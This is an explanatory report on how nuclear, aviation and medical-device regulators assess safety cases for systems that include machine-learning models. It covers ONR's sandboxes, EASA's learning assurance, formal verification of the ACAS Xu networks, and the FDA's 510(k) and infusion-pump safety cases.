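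### The sandboxes of 2023 and 2026

ONR has explored AI safety cases in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies and regulators work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. The first, a 2023 pilot, covered two uses of AI. Participants found that a model could perform worse on new data with a different level of noise, and that a model using several data streams would be less sensitive to a small change in one of them. They also advised operators to monitor for drift, for example as motors age.

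The second sandbox ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two use cases from four companies. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, were considering AI to inspect radiographs of welds. Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, were considering it to characterise radioactive waste. HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator joined ONR on the weld case, and the Environment Agency joined it on the waste case. The partners also included the University of York and the testing company TÜV SÜD.

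The participants met in workshops that ranged from two hours online to a full day in person. For each use case they drafted parts of a mock assurance case with three main claims: that the company has defined the requirements well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. All the models were of the easiest kind to assess. Each performed one task, learned from labelled examples and had fixed parameters. The project excluded generative AI and models that keep learning.

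| System | Performance | Other safeguards | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Target: detect 90% of actionable defects, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with actionable defects and a sample of the others | About £20 million for a typical new-build project |
| Sludge measurement | Target: characterise at least 2 of every 3 drops correctly | Qualified staff decide how far to fill each waste container | £100 million to £500 million |
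| Waste sorting | About 80% detection at present | A separate gamma detector that does not use AI | More than £400 million |

In the weld system, one model separates clear films from those with defects, and a second decides which defects are serious enough to need action. The 90% detection target is the existing industry standard. A developer can demonstrate it by testing the system on 29 films with actionable defects and finding all 29, because a system with a true detection rate of 90% would do so only about 5% of the time. If the system missed one, the developer would need 46 films. Small tests are practical for this industry because careful manufacturing makes defects rare, although ONR notes that this also leaves developers short of training examples. Both models have to catch an actionable defect, so each would need to catch about 95% of them for the pair to reach 90%, if their errors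 were independent.

Even a system that meets the target may miss one actionable defect in ten. Those films are cleared, and the radiographer checks cleared films only occasionally. If she rechecks 1 in 20, she will see about 1 in 20 of the missed defects, and the rest will depend on later safeguards, perhaps a pressure test. The developers also trained and tested their models only on images with defects, so their test could not measure how often the system would reject a sound weld. That rate matters because a developer can usually reduce missed defects by accepting more false alarms, and each false alarm may mean unnecessary rework.

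The sludge system would help staff decide how far to fill a waste container. A camera films a drop of sludge, a model traces its changing outline, and established formulas convert the change of shape into a measure of how runny the sludge is. If the model were right about each drop 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get at least two drops right in about 90% of sets of three (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But drops of the same sludge under the same lamp probably produce similar errors, so the true figure could be closer to 80%. The target was preliminary, and the company had not yet collected its training data, which it would probably create by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig.

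The sorting system has the hardest record to match, because the current process sends nothing to the wrong category. Staff identify the items by eye and check them for gamma radiation. The companies want to work faster without introducing errors, but the model detects only about 80% of the items. The gamma detector verifies the items that the model picks out, so it can correct a wrong pick. Whether the missed 20% are dangerous depends on what the model is meant to pick out. If it picks low-level items out of more radioactive waste, a missed item goes into more expensive storage. If it picks out the more radioactive items, a missed one could leave with the low-level waste unless something else measures it.

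ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposals would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. Whether they could meet safety and environmental requirements would depend on the detailed design, the context and the quality of the assurance. ONR also said its findings were not a formal regulatory position and that an independent regulatory team would assess any real application.

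This conclusion is modest because it rests on discussions and limited information, and a mock case can show what evidence a company needs without showing that the company has it. One of the project's stated aims was to speed up the use of AI, so ONR had a reason to look for ways to make the proposals work. It still warned that AI can fail in less predictable ways than ordinary software, and that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point. It also wanted companies to consider how reliance on AI might erode their staff's skills. For example, a radiographer who rarely looks at ordinary films may gradually become worse at checking the model.

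For early use, ONR advised starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. At the waste plant, staff might check every item at first, count the model's errors and then decide how much checking to keep. The company would have to plan for this when it designs the plant, because a checking station may be hard to add later.

### High-consequence uses and the system around the model

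Adelard's findings were more pessimistic. According to ONR's summary, research had so far failed to identify suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. Adelard describes the difficulty of defining what a model should do, together with the limits of testing, as "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software.

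The sandbox is consistent with this, because none of its proposals relied on a model alone. Adelard also found that companies could use AI successfully in many nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology. ONR says it is now "seeing indications" that a suitable system architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. ONR's statement applies to the whole system, so an operator cannot use it to claim that the model inside is reliable.

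Adelard sets out three alternative claims that an operator can make in a safety case that includes an AI model. One is that the plant tolerates any failure of the model. For instance, a model might adjust a pump's speed within a range where every speed is safe. The operator still has to explain why the model is worth having, since a random number generator kept within the same range would be equally safe.

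A safety case can also argue that a separate safeguard will prevent the model's errors from causing harm. This might be a monitor that checks whether conditions suit the model, such as a light sensor beside a camera, or one that blocks any output outside a safe range. A narrow safe range makes the monitor simpler and more convincing, but may remove most of the benefit of using AI. Many models also produce a confidence score, but Adelard advises against treating it as a probability or relying on it during operation.

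For some tasks, it is far easier to check an answer than to find it, so conventional software can monitor an AI model even if it could not replace the model. For example, a model might propose a thousand designs for a shielding wall, nearly all of them useless, while a conventional simulation rejects the bad ones. The model could then have a very high failure rate and still be useful, provided that the simulation is sound. For other tasks, including much image recognition, conventional software that could recognise every wrong answer could also produce the right one, so nobody would need the model.

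When no automatic monitor is good enough, operators tend to rely on people. This helps only if the person can recognise the error and act in time. Adelard notes that a human "in the loop" often serves as a "liability sink", someone who takes responsibility for a decision that nobody could properly check.

The third argument is that the AI removes a greater risk than it creates. A robot with an imperfect vision model may be acceptable if it replaces a worker who would otherwise receive a radiation dose on every shift. This argument fits the ALARP duty, but the operator must estimate how often the model will fail, which is the hardest figure for it to support.

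For deciding where to begin, Adelard rates the risk of a proposed use by the effect of a failure and by how easily somebody, or a conventional monitor, would notice it:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure is hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard designed this scheme for control systems in operating plants, but it also helps in assessing the sandbox proposals. A missed weld defect could stay hidden for years, so the weld system would belong in the lower row, and its rating would depend on what the weld holds in. The sludge system would probably rate lower if staff could easily see that a reading was absurd.

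Adelard recommends starting with the least critical uses and developing methods for models with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It judges that the British nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases, in which researchers identify the gaps. The first AI systems for low-integrity tasks would follow in the second phase, within about five years. Justifying critical systems, such as those in control rooms, would come in a third phase of three to ten years. Adelard says the pace will depend on the industry's appetite for AI and the speed of research.

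### What Britain, Canada and the United States agreed in 2024

Adelard based its risk ratings on a paper that ONR published in September 2024 with the nuclear regulators of Canada and the United States. The three regulators sorted uses of AI into four boxes on a diagram, according to how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The sandbox was partly an attempt to move cautiously from the lowest-risk box towards the middle of the diagram.

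The regulators advised developers in general terms to use existing engineering principles where they apply, consider the people and organisations around the system, choose a suitable architecture, manage the system throughout its life and document the assurance case. They also warned that staff may distrust a model and second-guess everything it does, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it and are no longer an effective backup.

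The paper gives the three countries a common vocabulary but doesn't set a test for approving a system. Adelard complains that published AI principles rarely explain how to apply them to a particular device, and wants the British industry to turn its own principles into claims that companies can support with evidence.

### The American licensing standard

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may issue an operating licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the company can run the plant without endangering public health and safety. The company submits a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose as a British safety case. NRC staff review it against a published plan that lists, system by system, what they should examine and what they will normally accept.

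NRC rules are also more specific. They require a reactor's protection system to meet a named standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whereas a British operator may choose a standard and justify its choice. An American company therefore has a clearer idea of what will satisfy the regulator, as long as its technology resembles the kind the rules were written for. Otherwise, it may have to ask the NRC to approve an alternative. ONR argues that its own approach accommodates AI better. This is plausible, but ONR is not a neutral judge, and the flexibility leaves British operators less certain about what an inspector will accept.

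The differences continue after licensing. An American operator can change its plant without prior approval if the change passes the tests in the NRC's rules. Among other things, the change must not make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction, or make possible a malfunction with a different kind of result from those already analysed. An operator would find it hard to show that a model meets either condition if nobody can list the model's failures in advance. A tool that searches maintenance documents would probably pass, but a model inside a reactor's protection system would almost certainly need the NRC's approval first.

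The NRC's work on AI has so far been mostly preparation. Its strategic plan, published in May 2023 and running to 2027, focuses on training staff and getting ready to review applications. The plan grades AI by autonomy, from providing information, through advice and limited control, to full autonomy. These levels are similar to Adelard's. In a later study for the NRC, the Southwest Research Institute looked for gaps in the existing guidance and found, for example, guides that assume a person will carry out a task.

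AI is also starting to be used for the paperwork in American nuclear licensing. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to draft engineering and safety analysis reports for nuclear projects. Human engineers are supposed to check the drafts.

### The revised principles and shorter safety cases

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained in 2025 that British safety cases had grown too long and complicated, and found the whole system of regulation "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". It also wanted the nuclear industry to use more AI, and cited the sandbox work of ONR and the Environment Agency as a success.

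These two wishes conflict. A safety case for a conventional alarm can simply cite a familiar standard. For an AI alarm, the operator has to justify the training data, explain how it will notice failures, describe the monitors and show that staff can take over. The draft principles partly resolve this by requiring less detail where the risk is low, so the case for a model that schedules maintenance on a car park barrier should need only a few pages. But they also require a more rigorous demonstration where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, so a short case for an AI component in a reactor's safety system is hard to imagine.

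ONR began reviewing the principles in September 2025 and originally planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025). The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the final text is expected in December 2026 (Nuclear Industry Association, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, 2026). The new edition will be the first full update since 2014.

The draft renames the objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" to make clear that they guide inspectors' attention and are not targets for operators. The largest changes concern radiation in normal operation. The yearly dose below which ONR would direct its attention elsewhere rises from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts for employees who do not work with radiation, and from 0.02 to 0.1 for people outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, most of it natural.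 The values of the two targets for deaths in accidents do not change.

Inspectors should stop seeking improvements below the new level only if the operator's estimate of the risk is credible, and for AI this condition may matter more than the level itself. Suppose an operator calculates a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, but only by assuming that a model fails once in 1,000 demands. If the true rate is once in 100 and the rest of the calculation scales with it, the risk is 1 in 200,000, well above the level at which ONR would stop seeking improvements. An inspector would have to examine the evidence for the failure rate before accepting that the plant needs no further attention.

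The draft also replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", partly to include chips whose logic is configured after manufacture. It also covers the use of AI to write safety cases. The owner of a case must make sure that any material from an AI tool is suitable for its purpose, and must tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR itself used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the new principles.

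ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the findings of the government's expert panel, and is open to revising it again after 2026 to cover developments that take longer to work out.

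## How do aviation regulators judge a system that includes AI?

A company that wants to put AI in an aircraft applies for a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. It shows, rule by rule, that its design complies, but does not usually write a safety case. In air traffic control, however, European and British providers must justify changes to their systems with an argument that is effectively a safety case, though it is not called one.

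An aircraft project starts with the certification basis, the list of rules that the regulator and the applicant agree the design must meet. For a large airliner, most of these rules come from a standard code, called Part 25 in America and CS-25 in Europe. If the design has a feature the code's writers did not foresee, the regulator can add a special condition, a rule written for that product alone. A machine-learning model that influenced how the aircraft flew would very probably need one. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, special conditions and exemptions can require extra data from the applicant and extra analysis by the FAA, which has proposed revising Part 25, partly to deal better with new technologies.

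The applicant then proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as a calculation or a flight test. Industry bodies write standards that regulators accept for this purpose. An applicant may use another method if it can convince the regulator, but following the standard is usually quicker. The evidence is spread over hundreds of documents. Nobody has to write down why meeting all the rules makes this particular aircraft safe, because the rule-makers made that judgement in advance, for technology they knew.

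### Changes to air traffic control

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2017/373 governs air traffic services, and Britain kept it in domestic law after leaving the EU. It applies to changes in the "functional system", which includes people and procedures as well as equipment. Suppose an air traffic service provider wants to use a model that detects from runway camera footage when a landing aircraft has turned off and alerts the controller, who can then clear the next one sooner. The provider must notify the regulator and carry out a safety assessment. In the assessment, the provider identifies hazards, such as the model indicating an empty runway while an aircraft is still on it. The provider then sets safety criteria, analyses the risks, checks that the changed system meets the criteria and specifies what it will monitor afterwards.

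The assessment must contain a "complete, documented and valid argument" that the criteria are right and that the system will meet them and continue to do so. The companies in ONR's second sandbox based their mock assurance cases on nearly the same claims.

Under the criteria, the service must normally be predicted to be as safe after the change as before. A provider may depart from this if it can argue that a temporary loss of safety will lead to a later improvement, or that a permanent loss brings other benefits, but the resulting risk must still be acceptable. As with automated driving, the comparison is with current practice, which is not always obvious. In fog, for example, tower controllers space aircraft further apart because they cannot see the runway. The provider would have to compare the model with that slow and cautious procedure, not with the controller's eyesight.

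The regulator decides which changes to review by weighing how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider, so a tower's first AI system is a strong candidate for review. If the regulator reviews a change, the provider cannot put the change into use until the regulator approves the argument.

The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control. It has started a project to ease controllers' workload with AI, but *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant as saying that the effort is not focused on "safety critical functions".

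### Failure conditions and their permitted rates

For equipment on an aircraft, engineers first ask how each function could fail, before anyone decides whether a model will perform it. An automatic landing system, for example, might lose its guidance and warn the pilot, or it might give wrong guidance without a warning. Engineers call each of these a failure condition and classify it by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Losing guidance at 1,000 feet with a clear warning may be minor, because the pilot can climb away and try again, but wrong guidance at 50 feet without a warning is catastrophic.

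For large airliners, the class determines both how often the failure may happen and how rigorously the company must develop the software:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
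| Major | Much higher workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The classification depends heavily on what engineers assume the crew will do, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions on the 737 MAX proved wrong.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. The guidance assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divides this rate equally among them, which allows each one per billion hours. A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, so designers duplicate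 critical equipment. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

These calculations cover parts that break at random. They include no failure rate for software mistakes, because a program with a mistake fails every time the triggering conditions arise, and engineers have no accepted way to predict how often that will happen. Regulators instead require more careful development when the consequences of failure are worse. This approach is called development assurance, and its levels are labelled A to E. The main guide to developing aircraft systems, ARP4754B from the standards body SAE International, lets a company use a lower level when the design provides independent protection. If a catastrophic failure would require two independent functions to go wrong, the company can develop one at level A and the other at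 level C, or both at level B.

A machine-learning model shares features with both sides of this division. It gets a certain fraction of its inputs wrong, which looks like a failure rate, but it also makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, as faulty software does.

### Where a neural network breaks the trace

DO-178C is the standard for aircraft software, and its objectives depend on tracing. Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up, or when the pilot presses a test button. The developer turns this into software requirements, refines them until a programmer can write code from them, and links each one to specific lines of code and to tests. A reviewer can follow the links from the requirements to confirm that each has code and a test, and from the code back to the requirements to look for code that serves no requirement and might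 do something nobody wanted.

The developer also measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The warning has three conditions, so there are eight possible combinations, but testing four well-chosen ones is enough.

Now suppose the software is a neural network that finds runways in camera images. A neural network is a machine-learning model built from many simple units in layers. The program that runs it is short and easy to trace. It multiplies the inputs by the parameters, adds the results, typically sets negative sums to zero and passes the numbers to the next layer. The same lines run for every image, so a test with a single photograph of an empty field could cover nearly all of the code without showing whether the network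 recognises runways. As with the model that looks for cracks at a nuclear plant, that ability lies in parameters that nobody can trace to a requirement.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which found that for machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." A neural network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, although the paper suggests otherwise. But the network lacks a reason, written down in advance, why a particular image should lead to a particular answer.

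SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Two years later the committee published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards cannot reliably be used to certify AI.

### What EASA wants to put in its place

EASA set out its alternative in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn those ideas into detailed specifications. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, but new aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

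The first step is to classify the system by how the work is divided between the AI and people. The levels below are EASA's, with invented examples:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions | Removing noise from archived sensor data |
| 1A | Assists a person | Highlighting nearby aircraft on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Ranking airports for a diversion |
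| 2A | Cooperates with a person who oversees it | Flying an approach that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person | Agreeing with the pilot how to share tasks after an engine failure |
| 3A | Acts alone, but people can override it | A delivery drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Acts alone, and nobody can override it | A drone with no supervisor |

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, seems to belong at level 1B. It was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026, and its maker says "the pilot remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

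EASA also adjusts its requirements to the severity of a failure, because an AI system with little autonomy can still pose a high risk. A display that fails to highlight an approaching aircraft could contribute to a collision, while a fully autonomous controller for the cabin lights could hardly hurt anyone. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. The concept paper had already anticipated limits on AI components at assurance levels A and B.

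The developer must next define the model's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For the runway detector, these might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways and a normal angle of descent. This definition replaces part of the missing specification, because a developer can state which conditions the images must cover even though nobody can describe every image of a runway.

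Proving that they are covered is harder. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the domain. One method it suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check the data and the model's behaviour in each. If the runway detector's domain has eight parameters, such as distance, height and the angle of the sun, and the developer divides each into ten intervals, it would need 100 million images to have just one per box. Developers also have little guidance on how to define the domain, so researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

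EASA replaces tracing with a controlled process it calls learning assurance. The developer writes requirements for both the data and the model, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. After training, the developer checks the model's performance and its stability under small changes to the input. The developer then installs the model on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again, because engineers often compress a model to fit, which can change how it behaves.

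EASA also expects a measurable limit on how much worse the model may do on new data, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes. If the runway detector missed the runway in 2% of 10,000 fresh test images, the developer could be 99% confident that the true rate was below about 2.4%. That figure could go into the aircraft's safety assessment, but it is far above one in a billion, and it holds only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture in service.

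Two further parts of the scheme, explainability and risk mitigation, address questions that testing does not settle. Explainability requires that users and investigators get enough information to understand the system's outputs and limits. A pilot may need only a short reason for a warning, while an accident investigator needs recorded inputs and outputs. Risk mitigation addresses the remaining uncertainty, for example with a conventional monitor or a backup. Like Adelard, EASA (2026) warns against simply placing a human "in the loop" and wants the person to have training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

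The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the proposal could go too far. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work, and that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other system. Taken literally, the last demand would keep neural networks out of any function that needs DO-178C traceability. EASA says it will expect the same level of safety but accept different evidence for it. Nobody has yet shown that a model developed under learning assurance makes as few dangerous errors as conventional software at the same level, so it is unclear whether the new evidence is as good. But nobody derived the DO-178C levels from measured failure rates either. Regulators trust them mainly because software developed this way has a good record over several decades.

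### The state of the rules in late 2026

None of this is binding yet. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to Ryan. The proposal covers only level 1 and 2 systems, which assist people or work with them. A second proposal is meant to connect the general requirements to the rules for individual fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends its guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

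The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the detailed standard that developers would follow, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to its August 2025 briefing to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The standard was still a draft at the start of December, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists 31 December 2026 as the target. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

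The FAA has not gone as far. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* dates from July 2024, and Version I still appears to be the current edition. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance says UAS could help shape* reports that the FAA believes the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap gives principles for developing one. It separates AI that has finished learning from AI that learns in operation, favours small steps, and treats AI as a tool without attributing human qualities to it. It also relies on industry standards, so a delay to ARP6983 holds up the FAA as well.

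Another FAA principle is to match the evidence to the type of aircraft. On the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, its guidance permits a catastrophic failure about once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than on an airliner, and usually accepts software at level C. AI developers may therefore find it easier to start with small aircraft.

Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA sets no dates. EASA does, but accounts of them differ. Weitering reports that EASA expects AI to team up with pilots this decade and autonomous airliners to arrive around 2050. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035.

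### Collision avoidance with a neural network

The best-studied attempt to prove properties of a neural network in aviation involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to score each possible piece of advice in a vast number of situations, and stored the scores in a table. In the version that researchers studied, the system could advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes.

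This is an unusually favourable case. Each network has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Dividing each input's range into ten intervals produces just 100,000 boxes. The table gives the right answer for every situation on its grid, so the developer has the detailed specification that a runway detector lacks. The developer therefore only has to show that the networks can replace the table without giving dangerous advice.

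Testing cannot establish this for every possible input, but Reluplex, a program published in 2017 by Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University, can sometimes prove it. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is ordinary linear algebra. There are 2 to the power of 300 combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that would break a stated property and considers both states of a unit only when necessary. It either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

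The published results for early ACAS Xu networks were mixed, although *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes this work as proving ten properties of them. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks it checked would advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a set range of distances and speeds. It ran out of time on another property and found a counterexample to a third. With a large vertical separation and earlier advice to turn weakly left, a network could recommend something other than continuing that turn or stopping it. The counterexample is still useful because it shows a developer exactly where the network goes wrong, an error that millions of random tests could easily have missed.

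Even a complete set of proofs would not be enough to show that the system is safe. The properties concern the advice at one moment, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft respond. The proofs also take the measured distance and speed as correct, and a sensor may be faulty. They apply to the network as a mathematical object, so the developer has to show separately that rounding on the aircraft's computer does not change the advice. Finally, the table may contain mistakes, which a network that copied it perfectly would reproduce.

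In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design that keeps part of the table as a conventional backup. Before the system enters service, the developer divides the inputs into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, that the network's advice agrees with the table's. The aircraft uses the network in boxes where the proof succeeds and the original table entries, which the designers call a safety net, in the rest. A short conventional program checks which box the aircraft is in and selects the source. If proofs failed for 5% of a 2-gigabyte table, the backup would need about 100 megabytes, so the hybrid would keep much of the network's memory saving.

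This suits the existing rules well because engineers can trace the selecting program and the table to requirements in the usual way, and the network gives advice only where a proof supports it. Regulators would normally treat wrong collision-avoidance advice as at least hazardous, which calls for level B. That is one of the levels at which EASA expects to restrict AI, so a developer who used the network alone would have to argue for an exception.

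The design is harder to apply to a runway detector. The detector's input is a camera image with perhaps a million pixels, and no table lists the right answer for each image. Nobody can write "there is a runway in this picture" as a formula about pixels, so a program like Reluplex has no complete property to prove. It can show that a slight change in brightness would not alter the answer for one particular image, but that is little evidence that the detector will work at another airport. The developer has to rely instead on tests within the defined conditions, a comparison with satellite navigation or radio guidance, and a pilot who can abandon the landing.

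## How do medical-device regulators judge AI?

A medical device can be lawful to sell even if it harms some patients, as long as it helps patients enough to justify the harm. Aviation has no equivalent rule, so an aircraft maker can't justify a higher crash rate by offering shorter journeys. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks, but in practice most AI devices reach American patients because they resemble a device already on sale.

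### Benefit against risk

A hypothetical model marks suspicious spots on chest scans. Of 10,000 people scanned, 100 have early lung cancer, and doctors working without the model miss 30 of them. The developer can adjust the model's sensitivity. Each false alarm leads to a biopsy, and 1 biopsy in 100 causes a serious complication.

| Setting | Cancers missed | Extra biopsies | Serious complications |
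|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Low sensitivity | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Medium sensitivity | 10 | 300 | 3 |
| High sensitivity | 8 | 1,500 | 15 |

At medium sensitivity, the model finds 20 more cancers than doctors alone but adds 3 complications. At high sensitivity, it finds another 2 cancers but adds another 12 complications, which looks like a bad trade-off. The FDA could therefore reasonably approve the model at medium sensitivity and refuse it at high sensitivity.

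The FDA has no common unit for comparing a missed cancer with a collapsed lung, whereas a British factory owner can convert both sides of an ALARP calculation into pounds. FDA reviewers consider how severe and lasting each effect is, how certain the figures are, what other tests exist, and how much risk patients with the disease would accept. The figures also depend on the hospital. At one where 5 biopsies in 100 caused complications instead of 1, the medium setting would lead to 15 complications.

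### Substantial equivalence

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It does a full review of benefits and risks before approval mainly for class III devices, such as heart valves. For most class II devices, the manufacturer instead files a notification called a 510(k), which compares its product with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale.

The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. According to an industry guide, *FDA Guidance on AI in Medical Devices*, about 96–97% of AI devices take this route, 2–3% use De Novo, a route for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, and under 1% go through full approval. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI/ML SaMD Guidance Compliance*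 cites a Reuters count of 1,357 authorised AI devices in February 2026. If that count and the 96–97% share are about right, some 1,300 AI devices reached the market by comparison with another product.

The manufacturer of the new device doesn't have to argue that the predicate is itself good enough, and the predicate's manufacturer may only have compared its own product with a still older one. Small losses can also add up along such a chain. Suppose the first cancer detector found 90% of tumours, and each successor counted as equivalent if its detection rate was at most 2 percentage points lower than that of the device before it. The fifth successor could find only 80% of tumours, even though every device had passed its comparison.

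Two models with the same average error rate can also make different mistakes. An older model might miss 10% of tumours roughly at random, while a newer one misses just as many, but nearly all in patients with scarred lungs. A manufacturer that reports only the overall rate would show the models to be equivalent, even though the newer one is worse for those patients. Comparing detection rates also doesn't show how doctors use the model's marks or whether patients live longer.

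The 510(k) process does not require a manufacturer to set out one complete argument that its device is acceptably safe. It does address safety in other ways. The statute now requires evidence of comparable safety when the technology differs, reviewers can ask for clinical data, and the FDA can attach special requirements to a whole type of class II device. A lower court's description of the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety", which the US Supreme Court endorsed in 1996, is therefore somewhat too harsh today.

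### The infusion pump guidance

Infusion pumps are the exception. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In 2010 the FDA ordered the manufacturer Baxter to recall about 200,000 pumps from American hospitals. The reported problems included software errors, failed alarms, flat batteries, broken parts, and screens and keypads that misled nurses. For example, if a keypad registers one press as two, a nurse who enters a rate of 5 ml an hour can set the pump to 55.

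In some reports of pump problems, the manufacturer couldn't identify the cause. FDA (2014) later found that many of the problems lay in the design, and that manufacturers could have corrected them while checking and testing the design. Most of these pumps had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which compared them with earlier pumps, and that comparison had not exposed the faults.

The FDA issued draft guidance on infusion pumps in April 2010, tried out safety cases with manufacturers, and published the final version in December 2014. That version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends that manufacturers of new or modified pumps submit a "safety assurance case", which the FDA also calls a safety case. In *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a document supporting the change, the agency explained that the manufacturer would have to describe explicitly "how and why"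 its device met the safety requirements.

The safety case has the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must argue that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards: delivering a drug in the wrong amount or at the wrong time, delivering the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as an electric shock or air in a vein. The FDA lists possible causes under eight headings, from software to the way people use the pump, and tells manufacturers to look for others. Each pump needs its own case, which the manufacturer should maintain for as long as the pump is in use.

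Besides a list of hazards and fixes, the FDA asks manufacturers to justify the criteria by which they judge a safety measure good enough. It also asks for a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that their search for hazards was complete.

The pump alarm example in the opening section shows why the second request matters. The FDA's list of hazards includes a sudden dose after a blockage, which can happen when a nurse straightens the tube and the built-up pressure pushes the drug through. The example's top claim covered only an unnoticed blockage, so even perfect evidence for it would not have addressed this hazard. The FDA also lists background noise, the weak point in the example's second claim, as a reason staff miss alarms.

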